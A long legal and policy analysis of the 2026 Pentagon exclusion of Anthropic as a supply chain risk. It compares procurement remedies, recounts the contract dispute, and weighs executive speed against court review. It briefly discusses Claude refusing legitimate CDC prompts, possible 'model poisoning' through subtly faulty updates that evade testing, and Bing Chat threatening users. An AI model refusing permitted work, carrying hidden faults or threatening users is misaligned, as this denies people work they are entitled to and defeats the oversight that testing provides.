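### Suspension and debarment

Officials can also use the ordinary procedures, suspension and debarment. The grounds for both are fraud, bribery, a serious breach of contract, or another cause serious enough to cast doubt on the company's present responsibility. Present responsibility roughly means that the government can trust the company to perform honestly and competently.

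An official can suspend a company at once if they have adequate evidence of misconduct and think the government needs immediate protection. The company then has 30 days to respond. A suspension normally ends after a year unless legal proceedings have begun.

Debarment takes longer, because the company has 30 days to answer before officials decide. But the company usually cannot win new contracts while it waits, because the exclusion starts when officials propose the debarment. If the company raises a genuine dispute over important facts, and the case does not rest on a conviction, it can appear with a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. Officials must show that their case is more likely than not to be true (a "preponderance of the evidence"). Debarment generally lasts no more than three years.

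Both measures apply throughout the executive branch. A company that disagrees can sue in federal district court, where judges apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. Endrias and Rozenshtein also cited a rule that lets officials exclude a company only to protect the government, "and not for purposes of punishment".

These procedures are fast enough for most emergencies, but they are better suited to excluding dishonest contractors than dangerous products. Officials might struggle to find grounds for debarring an honest developer whose model a foreign intelligence service had altered. A supply chain statute covers that case. The ordinary grounds for debarment also don't fit well when a developer openly refuses a contract term, since refusing to agree to a term is not a breach of contract.

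### Forcing a developer to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders, rather than shut the company out. Willful refusal is a crime. In March 2020, President Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors make ventilators. In 2023, President Biden used another part of the Act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their training and safety tests.

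Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic. He did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the government could use it to remove a developer's usage restrictions. A ruling would probably depend largely on the terms of the order.

An order for a model that the developer already sells, on terms it already offers, would be a fairly conventional use of the Act. It is less clear that the government could demand the same model without the usage restrictions. The government could argue that the Act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The developer could answer that Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Lawyers would then argue over whether those terms include usage restrictions or only things like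 price and delivery. Even if the developer is right that they include usage restrictions, Commerce can direct it to accept the order.

The government would have the most trouble with an order to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests, because the developer would have to make something it does not sell. The developer could also object under the First Amendment that officials were dictating the content of the model's answers.

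In Anthropic's case, the main question would have been the contract terms. The District Court found that the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare in the department's version of Claude were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. An order removing those two terms would have given the department most of what it wanted, although the model might still have refused some requests because of its training.

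### The routes compared

Officials can suspend a dishonest company immediately under the ordinary rules and exclude a risky product immediately under Section 4713, so speed alone does not explain why they would choose Section 3252. Unlike those routes, Section 3252 never requires officials to hear from the supplier, even after the exclusion takes effect. The department offered Anthropic 30 days to appeal, but the statute did not require it to.

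| Route | Speed | Prior notice | Scope | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | Days | None required by the statute | National security systems bought by the military | District court, but restricted if the secretary withholds his reasons |
| Section 4713, normal procedure | About a month or more | Yes, with 30 days to respond | One agency's purchases of information technology | D.C. Circuit only |
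| Section 4713, urgent bypass | Immediate, once the written findings are complete | None; notice follows "as soon as practicable" | Same as the normal procedure | D.C. Circuit only |
| FASCSA exclusion and removal orders | More than a month, after a council recommendation | Yes, with 30 days to respond | Civilian, defense or intelligence agencies; the whole government if all three officials act | D.C. Circuit only |
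| Suspension | Immediate | None; 30 days to respond afterwards | New contracts across the executive branch, and many subcontracts | District court |
| Debarment | New contracts stop at the proposal; the final decision takes a month or more | Yes, before the final decision | Same as suspension, usually for up to three years | District court |

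## How did the Pentagon come to exclude Anthropic, and on what evidence?

The Department of War began using Claude in 2024 in connection with military operations, according to the D.C. Circuit's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 the department also had Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security users and supplied through other companies' platforms.

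By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target and launch a strike on its own.

The department accepted these restrictions for about two years. During that time, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025 the department and GSA approved Claude for sensitive but unclassified data, and the agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July. The District Court found that the department had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

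That history is good evidence that officials had no earlier concerns about the company's security, but weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave if it disagreed with a military mission, which became the department's main worry.

### The talks over two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause that allowed any lawful use and also covered contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4 to March 4.

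Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He wrote on January 15 that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' failures, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

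But Anthropic also said that giving up the two restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values". This mattered for the negotiations because the department could not expect better models or more testing to resolve a moral objection, as they might a technical one.

The department held that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

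Both sides also made their case in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and on February 12 he discussed the subject in an interview with the *New York Times*. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the publicity.

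### From the ultimatum to the removal order

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe or insecure.

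Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Both threats make more sense as pressure to accept the contract term than as a response to fear of sabotage. A department that expected Anthropic to tamper with its models would hardly want to force the company to supply them.

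Amodei rejected the terms in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, but that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms.

President Trump acted before the deadline, posting an order at 3:47 p.m. on February 27 for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

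A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post of his own. He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with it, and called the decision "final". Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months.

Civilian agencies started to comply that day. GSA suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access.

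The department prepared the legal documents after the weekend. Michael's memorandum is dated Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice on March 4 that it was excluded. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

The department's chief information officer then ordered military offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and to include the ban in current and future contracts. The District Court dates this order March 5, while the D.C. Circuit dates it March 6, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the September opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny.

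According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by demanding up to six more months of Claude while banning contractors from using it. The delay suggests that officials did not expect sabotage in the near future, even though they had just given Anthropic a reason to be angry. But it is not very strong evidence against the Pentagon, because abruptly removing a model from military systems could disrupt operations.

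### The memorandum and the alleged veto

Michael's four pages were the only analysis behind the Section 3252 exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit also took the department's reasons largely from them. The record included a preliminary due diligence report by an outside vendor, dated February 26, but the District Court found that the report provided no evidence of the risks in question.

Michael was assessing a company he was still negotiating with. He knew the talks and the technology well, and he later explained that his office had taken over supply chain assessments for AI after a reorganization. But this process left out the intelligence assessment that the department's regulation required.

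According to the memorandum, the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable" negotiation into an "unacceptable national security threat". Michael gave four reasons for the change: Anthropic had insisted on restrictive terms, claimed a role in approving operations, used the talks for public relations, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. All four concern the company's behavior, and the memorandum's technical claims were about what such a company might do to its models.

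Michael wrote that the restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto", which he thought met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Amodei had denied wanting any say over military decisions. The District Court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two restrictions.

Michael gave a more specific basis in a court declaration on March 24. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits.

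This is probably the best evidence for the department's fear of a veto. Anthropic could regard the exception as a concession because it loosened a strict rule. An officer with a few minutes to act might care more that the mission depended on a company executive answering the phone and agreeing.

However, the veto would have existed only in the contract. If the officer had gone ahead without calling, the department might have broken the contract, but Anthropic could not have stopped the model.

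### What Anthropic could change in its models

Michael's more alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of drift, meaning the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could do any of this to a model the department was already running.

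A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. The developer sets the weights during training. Anthropic then gives a copy of the model to the department or its contractor, which runs it on a system that Anthropic cannot enter. Using the model does not change its weights, so a commander's staff would still have the same model after Anthropic objected to an operation.

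Anthropic supported this account with declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They stated that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down an installed model, or see what the department asks it. Claude Gov includes a monitoring program that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything.

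The government never produced evidence to the contrary. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that access to installed models was not the department's "true concern".

Updates are a more serious worry. Anthropic updates Claude by replacing the whole model with a newly trained one rather than patching it, and it can train the new model to refuse requests that the old one accepted. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic already trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom.

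It is not clear how much of this applies to the military. Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the *California Law Review*'s website. An outsider cannot tell from that answer which principles Claude Gov has learned.

Suppose analysts use Claude Gov to summarize intercepted messages, and Anthropic offers a new version trained to be more careful about privacy. The new version might refuse to summarize some messages, which testers would probably notice if they tried similar ones. They might miss a subtler fault, such as leaving out important details only when a message concerned a particular kind of operation. The government's lawyers feared that Anthropic could introduce such a fault deliberately, which they called "model poisoning".

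As a safeguard, cloud companies and the department tested each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that resembled real tasks. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. The department also decided when to install a new version, so if it distrusted one, it could keep the old model while it looked for another supplier.

Keeping the old model would not have worked for long, because AI was improving quickly. Bot Mutiny quotes the appeals court's view that the department could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". Hegseth's 30-day target for getting new models to military users would leave little time to check them for subtle faults.

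But the same problem exists with every supplier. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg reported. That description applies to any large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. To justify excluding only Anthropic, the department needed reason to think it was more likely than other suppliers to abuse its control over updates. Michael did not explain in his memorandum why testing would fail to catch such abuse, and the record contains no discussion of milder measures.

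The government had an actual example of Claude refusing official work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude rejected some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The District Court saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. The D.C. Circuit treated refusals of this kind as evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions could interfere with government work.

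Both points seem right. The CDC's experience shows that a developer's safety training can block legitimate work by accident, though it offers little evidence about sabotage. It is also relevant to contractors that use the commercial Claude, which has safeguards that monitor requests and can sometimes intervene in real time. If the truck-repair program in the earlier example relied on that version, Anthropic would have more influence over the program than over an installed copy of Claude Gov. Anthropic's evidence about installed models therefore countered the fear of a shutdown on classified systems, but it did not cover every product the exclusion affected.

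### The press and the question about Venezuela

Michael also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" while private talks continued. Anthropic had argued in public, but so had the department, and the emails between Michael and Amodei remained respectful. Public criticism might reasonably make officials expect a difficult partner, but it is poor evidence of secret tampering, especially by a company that had openly stated what it would not allow and had offered to help with its own replacement.

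The government later cited a harsher internal message from February 27, in which Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal with the department "safety theater" and accused both OpenAI and the department of lying. He also wrote that the administration disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. But the government's index dates the article that revealed the message to March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination. The message may have deepened the department's distrust afterwards, but nothing suggests that officials knew of it when they decided.

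Michael's last reason was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude "during a time of active military operations", although the contract clearly permitted that use. He later explained that this referred to a comment an Anthropic executive had made to one of the department's software contractors. Bot Mutiny recounts that media reports Anthropic put into the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

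Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to its tools being used in that operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

A supplier that asks about one mission might object to the next, and a commander would want to know that beforehand. But the record did not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the morality of the operation or Claude's ability to do the work. A written account from Palantir might have settled that, and the department had two months between the operation and the memorandum to ask for one.

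### How each side explained its motives

The department presented the exclusion as a matter of control and trust. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's real aim was to "seize veto power" over military operations, and that the department needed unrestricted access to Claude for every lawful purpose. The government's lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Thayer objected to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

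Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that Hegseth used a law against hostile saboteurs to exclude an American company as punishment for its public statements and its position in the negotiations.

The timing supports parts of both accounts. Hegseth had threatened to exclude Anthropic if it refused the term, and he ordered the exclusion at the deadline, a day after the company refused. That fits the government's claim that the dispute was about the contract. But he and the president announced the punishment before anyone had written the risk assessment, and their announcements attacked the company's ideology. Even the memorandum listed Anthropic's dealings with the press as one reason to distrust the company. The courts disagreed about which motive was decisive.

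The government's explanation also has a problem that neither motive resolves. Its lawyers told the California court that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Yet the department was willing to keep using Claude if Anthropic signed on February 27, which would not have removed such a fear.

Michael's email of March 4 shows him trying to finish a contract with Anthropic two days after he called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. That is also hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its models. The government argued that it would not have continued the talks if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech. The District Court thought officials might have been ready to make a deal quietly after punishing the company in public. The email does not settle which of them was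 right about the motive.

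## Why might a government need to act before the evidence is tested?

Whatever Hegseth's motives were, another secretary with better evidence might also want to exclude a supplier within days. The strength of the case for speed depends on what officials fear. In the Anthropic dispute, the government and its supporters used "supply chain risk" to mean three different dangers: someone could tamper with a product, the supplier could withdraw or limit its service, or the two sides could fail to agree on terms.

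### Tampering, withdrawal and disagreement

Tampering is the most urgent of these. Suppose an Army engineer discovers that the truck-repair program no longer warns about one kind of brake failure, though it did last week. The trucks are on the road, so the Army should stop relying on the program that day. Switching it off deals with the immediate danger. If officials suspect that someone at the developer is responsible, it makes sense to exclude the developer as well, because its models may be running in other systems.

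How urgent the threat of withdrawal is depends on how the government gets the model. A developer could cut off access immediately if it supplies the model through the cloud, but not if it has handed over a copy, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. Excluding the developer is an odd remedy because the government loses the model anyway, though it can then choose when, which could matter a lot before a military campaign. A second supplier, or a contract term requiring several months' notice before service ends, would give much the same protection if officials arranged it early enough.

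A disagreement over contract terms can nearly always wait, because the old terms apply while the parties negotiate. The department had worked under Anthropic's two restrictions for about two years. The disagreement would be urgent if the military suddenly needed a use that the terms forbid and that no other developer could provide, but excluding the developer would not provide it either.

People conflate these dangers partly because one can lead to another. A supplier that dislikes a mission might refuse to renew its contract, and a fanatical one might sabotage its product. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, supports the government's broad use of the term. O'Neill (2026), its chief legal affairs officer, wrote in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private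 veto claims" as serious supply chain concerns once a company is deeply involved in national security work. Thayer, a senior fellow there, argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

Thayer is right about that, but almost every software supplier can decline to renew a contract. The military routinely manages this risk by planning for replacements. The risk justifies early planning much more than it justifies skipping a hearing.

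### Harm that cannot be undone

In its first filing in California, the government repeated Michael's warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. If it did, soldiers could die before a judge had read the complaint. A wrongly excluded company loses money, but a court can later restore its eligibility for contracts. Officials should be willing to act on weaker evidence when doing so avoids a permanent mistake and risks only a reversible one.

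I think this reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it can make a short delay look more dangerous than it is.

Waiting 30 days for a hearing exposes the government only to harm that would happen in those 30 days. Suppose officials think there is a 1 percent chance in any year that a supplier will slip a dangerous fault into a new version of its model. Waiting for the hearing would then add a risk of about one in 1,200. The added risk would be smaller if the military installed no new versions during the hearing.

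Immediate exclusion is easiest to justify when harm is likely within days and officials cannot protect themselves by pausing the product or its updates. The department could have paused updates to Claude Gov.

The argument also relies on a mistaken exclusion being easier to reverse than it is. The appeals judges acknowledged in April that Anthropic was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm", Bloomberg reported. A customer that has rebuilt its product around a competitor's model may never return. The military can also suffer if it has to switch quickly to a model that does the job less well.

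### When proof may never come

Nobody can yet read a model's weights and list everything it will do, so testers mostly have to give it prompts and look at the answers. Suppose a hidden fault appears on one prompt in a million, because only those prompts mention a certain kind of operation. Ten thousand random tests would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals judges that Claude might contain "red line" restrictions the government did not know about. If a court required proof of such a fault, officials might not have any until it had caused harm.

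According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas asked at the May hearing whether, setting aside the heated rhetoric and the fear of a "kill switch", the department would not still be concerned that the model was unpredictable. But that concern, like Rao's about the "black box", also applied to Anthropic's competitors. Swingle suggested that the main issue was trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines" and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile posture" in the talks.

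Evidence about whether an AI developer can be trusted is much easier to get than evidence about its model's weights. Officials can often use emails and witnesses to find out within days whether an executive made a threat, how the company behaved in earlier disagreements, and whether its engineers have ever concealed a change. The difficulty of inspecting a model is therefore a poor reason not to check the accusations against its developer.

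The department did look for technical evidence. Michael told the California court about an audit of existing Anthropic software for "malicious or unintended software intrusions". The District Court noted that by August the government still had not claimed that the audit had found any. A clean audit should have made officials somewhat less suspicious, although it cannot rule out a well-hidden fault.

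Wang reports in *Anthropic v. Hegseth and DOD at the D.C. Circuit* that the judges asked how a court could give a fixed ruling on a technology whose abilities and risks keep changing. By the time a court has tested the evidence about one model, the military may want to use its successor. This is a good reason to keep hearings short, and an equally good reason to doubt a permanent exclusion, because the department's four-page assessment goes out of date as quickly as the court's evidence.

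### Waiting for evidence in AI policy

Legislators face a similar choice when they regulate AI. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can leave serious risks unaddressed.

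One reason Casper and colleagues give for acting early is that developers control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Another reason is that a good record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco industry kept asking for more research while it delayed regulation.

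A government that waited for a proven case of a developer sabotaging the military would act too late for the first victims. However, Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. They think it is a reason to adopt "process" rules, which govern how developers do that work, because requirements such as outside risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing knowledge.

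An exclusion is much closer to a substantive rule than to a process rule. It does not produce evidence, and it may reduce the amount available, since an agency that stops using a model has less reason to test it. A process rule addressing the department's worry might have required Anthropic to document its training changes before each new version and to let an outside team examine the results.

This would not stop a determined saboteur, who could falsify the documents. If officials have specific grounds to suspect sabotage, they should not rely on the supplier's paperwork, and a quick exclusion may be the right response. Without such grounds, Casper and colleagues' argument supports quick demands for information rather than quick exclusion.

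### Who should judge the danger?

Supporters of the exclusion also argue that elected leaders should make military decisions. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote after the April ruling that "military authority and operational control" belong to the commander-in-chief and the department. Thayer (2026) argued in *In Claude We Trust?* that no company should dictate the terms of war. A president who misjudges a threat is accountable to voters, unlike Amodei or a federal judge.

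Alexander Hamilton made the classic American case for a strong executive in Federalist No. 70, a 1788 essay defending the proposed Constitution. He argued that one president would act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group could, and that the public would know whom to blame. He was arguing against splitting the presidency among several people or tying it to a council, not against judges, and in Federalist No. 78 he defended the power of courts to strike down unconstitutional laws.

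Accountability is a good reason to let officials choose the terms on which the military buys AI, but a weaker reason to accept their word that a company is dangerous. That is a factual claim, and winning an election does not make it true. Accountability also requires that someone outside the department learn the officials' reasons. Hegseth sent six identical notices to congressional committees about the Section 3252 exclusion, and none discussed the less intrusive measures he had considered, as the statute requires. Thayer himself counted Congress among those who should set the terms of war, and thought it should settle the surveillance question.

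The government also relied on expertise in its May brief. It called Hegseth's decision a predictive national security assessment, the kind for which deference is "at its apex", according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' from 'demonstrably false premise' should...* If an intelligence agency reported that a foreign government had recruited an engineer at an AI company, a judge could read the report in private but would struggle to tell how reliable the informant was, and a hearing for the company might expose him.

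Two law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, developed this into a general theory in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about the American response to the September 11 attacks. They assume that security and liberty often compete, so a government facing a new threat has to rebalance them. They argue that in an emergency the executive has better information and can act faster, while judges have to rely on precedents from calmer times and procedures that take months. The executive will sometimes be wrong, but judges who know less cannot reliably identify its mistakes, so strict review would block good measures along with bad ones. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that officials panic or abuse their power more in emergencies than at other times. They want judges to defer heavily until the emergency is over.

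The argument for acting before the evidence is tested is most persuasive in the first days after an attack. It is less persuasive when the executive has had time to gather evidence and has no secrets that bear on the case. The United States was at war with Iran when Hegseth signed the determination against Anthropic, but the dispute had started the previous autumn. None of the administrative record in the California case was secret.

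Some people with military experience disagreed with Hegseth. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, former service secretaries, former senior national security officials and former defense secretary Leon Panetta filed briefs on Anthropic's side. AFPI filed the only outside brief for the government. Retired officials may not have seen current intelligence, and the number of briefs is weak evidence. But because experts disagreed, judges could doubt the department's prediction without setting their own military judgment against an expert consensus.

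An article in Just Security proposes a reasonable limit on deference. It accepts that the executive is usually better than courts at predicting threats, but argues that courts should still review cases where officials use a security power to punish someone and the record contradicts their stated reason. But a judge has to examine the record fairly closely to find out whether it contradicts that reason.

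### Could the department simply have stopped using Claude?

In March, Thayer expected the dispute to end with the government using another AI system. He cited Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI with drones. Google pulled out after its employees protested, and the Pentagon replaced it with Palantir without labelling Google a supply chain risk.

The department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic in a similar way, but contractors' products such as the truck-repair program could still have contained Claude. Officials could have banned Claude in the most sensitive of those contracts without publicly accusing Anthropic. This would have taken longer, and contractors might have asked the government to pay for replacing the model.

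A single exclusion saved less time than it seems, because military offices still had to write the ban into their contracts. Its main practical advantage was covering contracts that officials might have overlooked. The public label can also warn other agencies about a tampered product, but they hardly need a warning about a supplier's usage restrictions, which they can read for themselves.

The six-month phase-out, which Anthropic called a contradiction, is easier to reconcile with a fear that the company would withdraw Claude than with a fear that it would tamper with it. Bot Mutiny reports that the removal order required military offices to stop using Claude "as soon as practical" within the 180 days. A government that fears withdrawal may sensibly stop increasing its dependence on a supplier at once while it looks for replacements, but if it feared tampering, it would be leaving a suspect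 model in sensitive systems for months.

The phase-out was also long enough that a hearing would have caused little delay. If the department had notified Anthropic on March 4 under the normal Section 4713 procedure, the company's 30 days to respond would have ended on April 3, about five months before the deadline for removing Claude. Military offices could have looked for replacements and refused updates in the meantime. Instead, Anthropic had to ask for reconsideration afterwards, and it told the appeals court on June 4 that it had received the government's decision.

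Some civilian agencies removed Claude much faster than the military did. The Federal Housing Finance Agency's director announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told its staff to make Claude inaccessible. An office can replace a chatbot more easily than a military command can replace a model it uses in operations. Still, it is hard to see what emergency required the housing agency to act before anyone had heard from Anthropic.

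### Dangers that exclusion does not reach

Thayer also cites Amodei's warning that AI could become the most serious national security threat in a century. If the danger comes from what a model can do for anyone who uses it, excluding its developer from government work does little to reduce that danger. Suppose a model can find security holes in software faster than engineers can repair them. A criminal who rents the model can attack a hospital just as easily after the exclusion as before. To prevent such attacks, the government would have to restrict access to the model or require safeguards for every customer.

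The threat of exclusion might encourage developers to be more careful if officials used it against companies with poor security. In Anthropic's case, it pressured the company to drop two of its restrictions.

Exclusion can also deprive the government of a model it needs for defense. On April 7, about a month after the exclusion, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new model, Mythos, to protect software from attack. The company had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. According to news reports in the California record, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began deploying Mythos around mid-April.

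The District Court thought such cooperation was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would poison its models. Officials might have feared this and still decided that going without Mythos was riskier than using it. That could well have been sensible, but it required weighing the risk of sabotage against the model's benefits, which they had not done in the March memorandum.

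## Why might review by courts improve the response?

Officials who exclude a supplier within days must rely largely on what they already believe about it. If they are wrong, the military may give up a useful model and its contractors may rebuild their products unnecessarily, while any real danger remains. The case for review is that officials will make fewer such mistakes if they expect to explain themselves to a judge, and that courts will catch some of the mistakes they still make.

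### Letting the supplier answer

A developer knows things about its product that officials may not, such as who runs the computers and who can install a new version. Suppose an Army official thinks the developer behind the truck-repair program can read every repair record, when in fact the contractor runs its own copy of the model and no records leave its building. The developer could explain this in a one-page letter, and the Army could check it by calling the contractor. If nobody asks the developer, the contractor may spend months replacing a model that was never a risk.

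The Department of War made a mistake of this kind about remote access to Claude. Anthropic could not correct the mistake beforehand because it learned the factual basis for the exclusion only after suing. The government later complained that the company should have sent its technical explanation to the department instead of filing it in court. The District Court replied that this made little sense when Anthropic had not known what it needed to explain.

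About two weeks after Anthropic sued, Michael stopped claiming that the company could shut Claude off during an operation. This is good evidence that a supplier's answer can correct a mistake, but not that an answer would have changed the decision. By June 4 the department had ruled on Anthropic's request for reconsideration, and the exclusion stayed in place. In California, the government's lawyers argued that any procedural errors were harmless, partly because nobody could doubt Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action".

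The judge thought the official might still have changed his mind with better information. That is hard to believe, because he had already publicly called his decision "final", but it would be easier to believe of an official who had not yet announced a decision. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court said it "cannot presume" that an earlier chance to respond would have had no effect.

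Even if officials had still wanted to act, an answer might have led them to choose a milder measure, such as refusing new versions for a while.

The best objection to letting a supplier respond is that a guilty one would deny everything, and might use the warning to delete records or slip in one last update. This is a serious problem if the supplier can still do harm after the warning, but less so if the military controls what it installs, as it did with Claude Gov. In that case, officials can stop accepting updates and secure the evidence they need before they write to the supplier.

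Section 4713 normally requires an agency to hear from a supplier it wants to exclude, which the agency can do without a judge. Court review discourages officials from skipping this step, because a court may overturn the exclusion if they had no good reason to skip it.

### Finding the real reason

Having to give reasons also makes it harder for officials to use a security power to punish a critic. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW", and FIRE noted that he called the company's public statements "duplicitous" and "brand-building". Anthropic and its customers could read these remarks because the government had to file the memorandum in court. Otherwise they might have seen little more than the angry posts of February 27 and a formal letter.

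Retaliation is bad for security as well as unfair. If officials label a company a security risk and exclude it because it annoyed them, they have learned nothing about whether its models are safe. Other agencies may take the label as a warning of tampering. Once they realize that officials use it to retaliate, they may ignore it when the danger is real.

The record can also show how far an investigation had progressed. According to TechNet, Michael told the D.C. Circuit that the department was still working with counterintelligence and law enforcement to assess whether Claude contained hidden exploits, including ones planted by foreign nationals. In an emergency, it can be right to exclude a developer before investigating, but a judge who knows the order of events can ask what the suspicion was based on at the time.

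A false reason has to fit facts that its author cannot edit, so courts can sometimes detect one even in a carefully written memorandum. A more careful official would have left out the complaints about the press, but the judge would still have had Hegseth's post and Michael's friendly email of March 4. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match the evidence of how officials had decided. Still, officials may learn to write better memoranda, and review may mostly catch the careless ones.

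Courts do not always overturn a sound decision because of one angry remark, though officials might also fear that they will. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, considered an executive order that a federal employees' union had challenged as retaliation. The talking points issued with the order included hostile remarks, but the order had a legitimate security basis, and the court thought the government would have issued it anyway.

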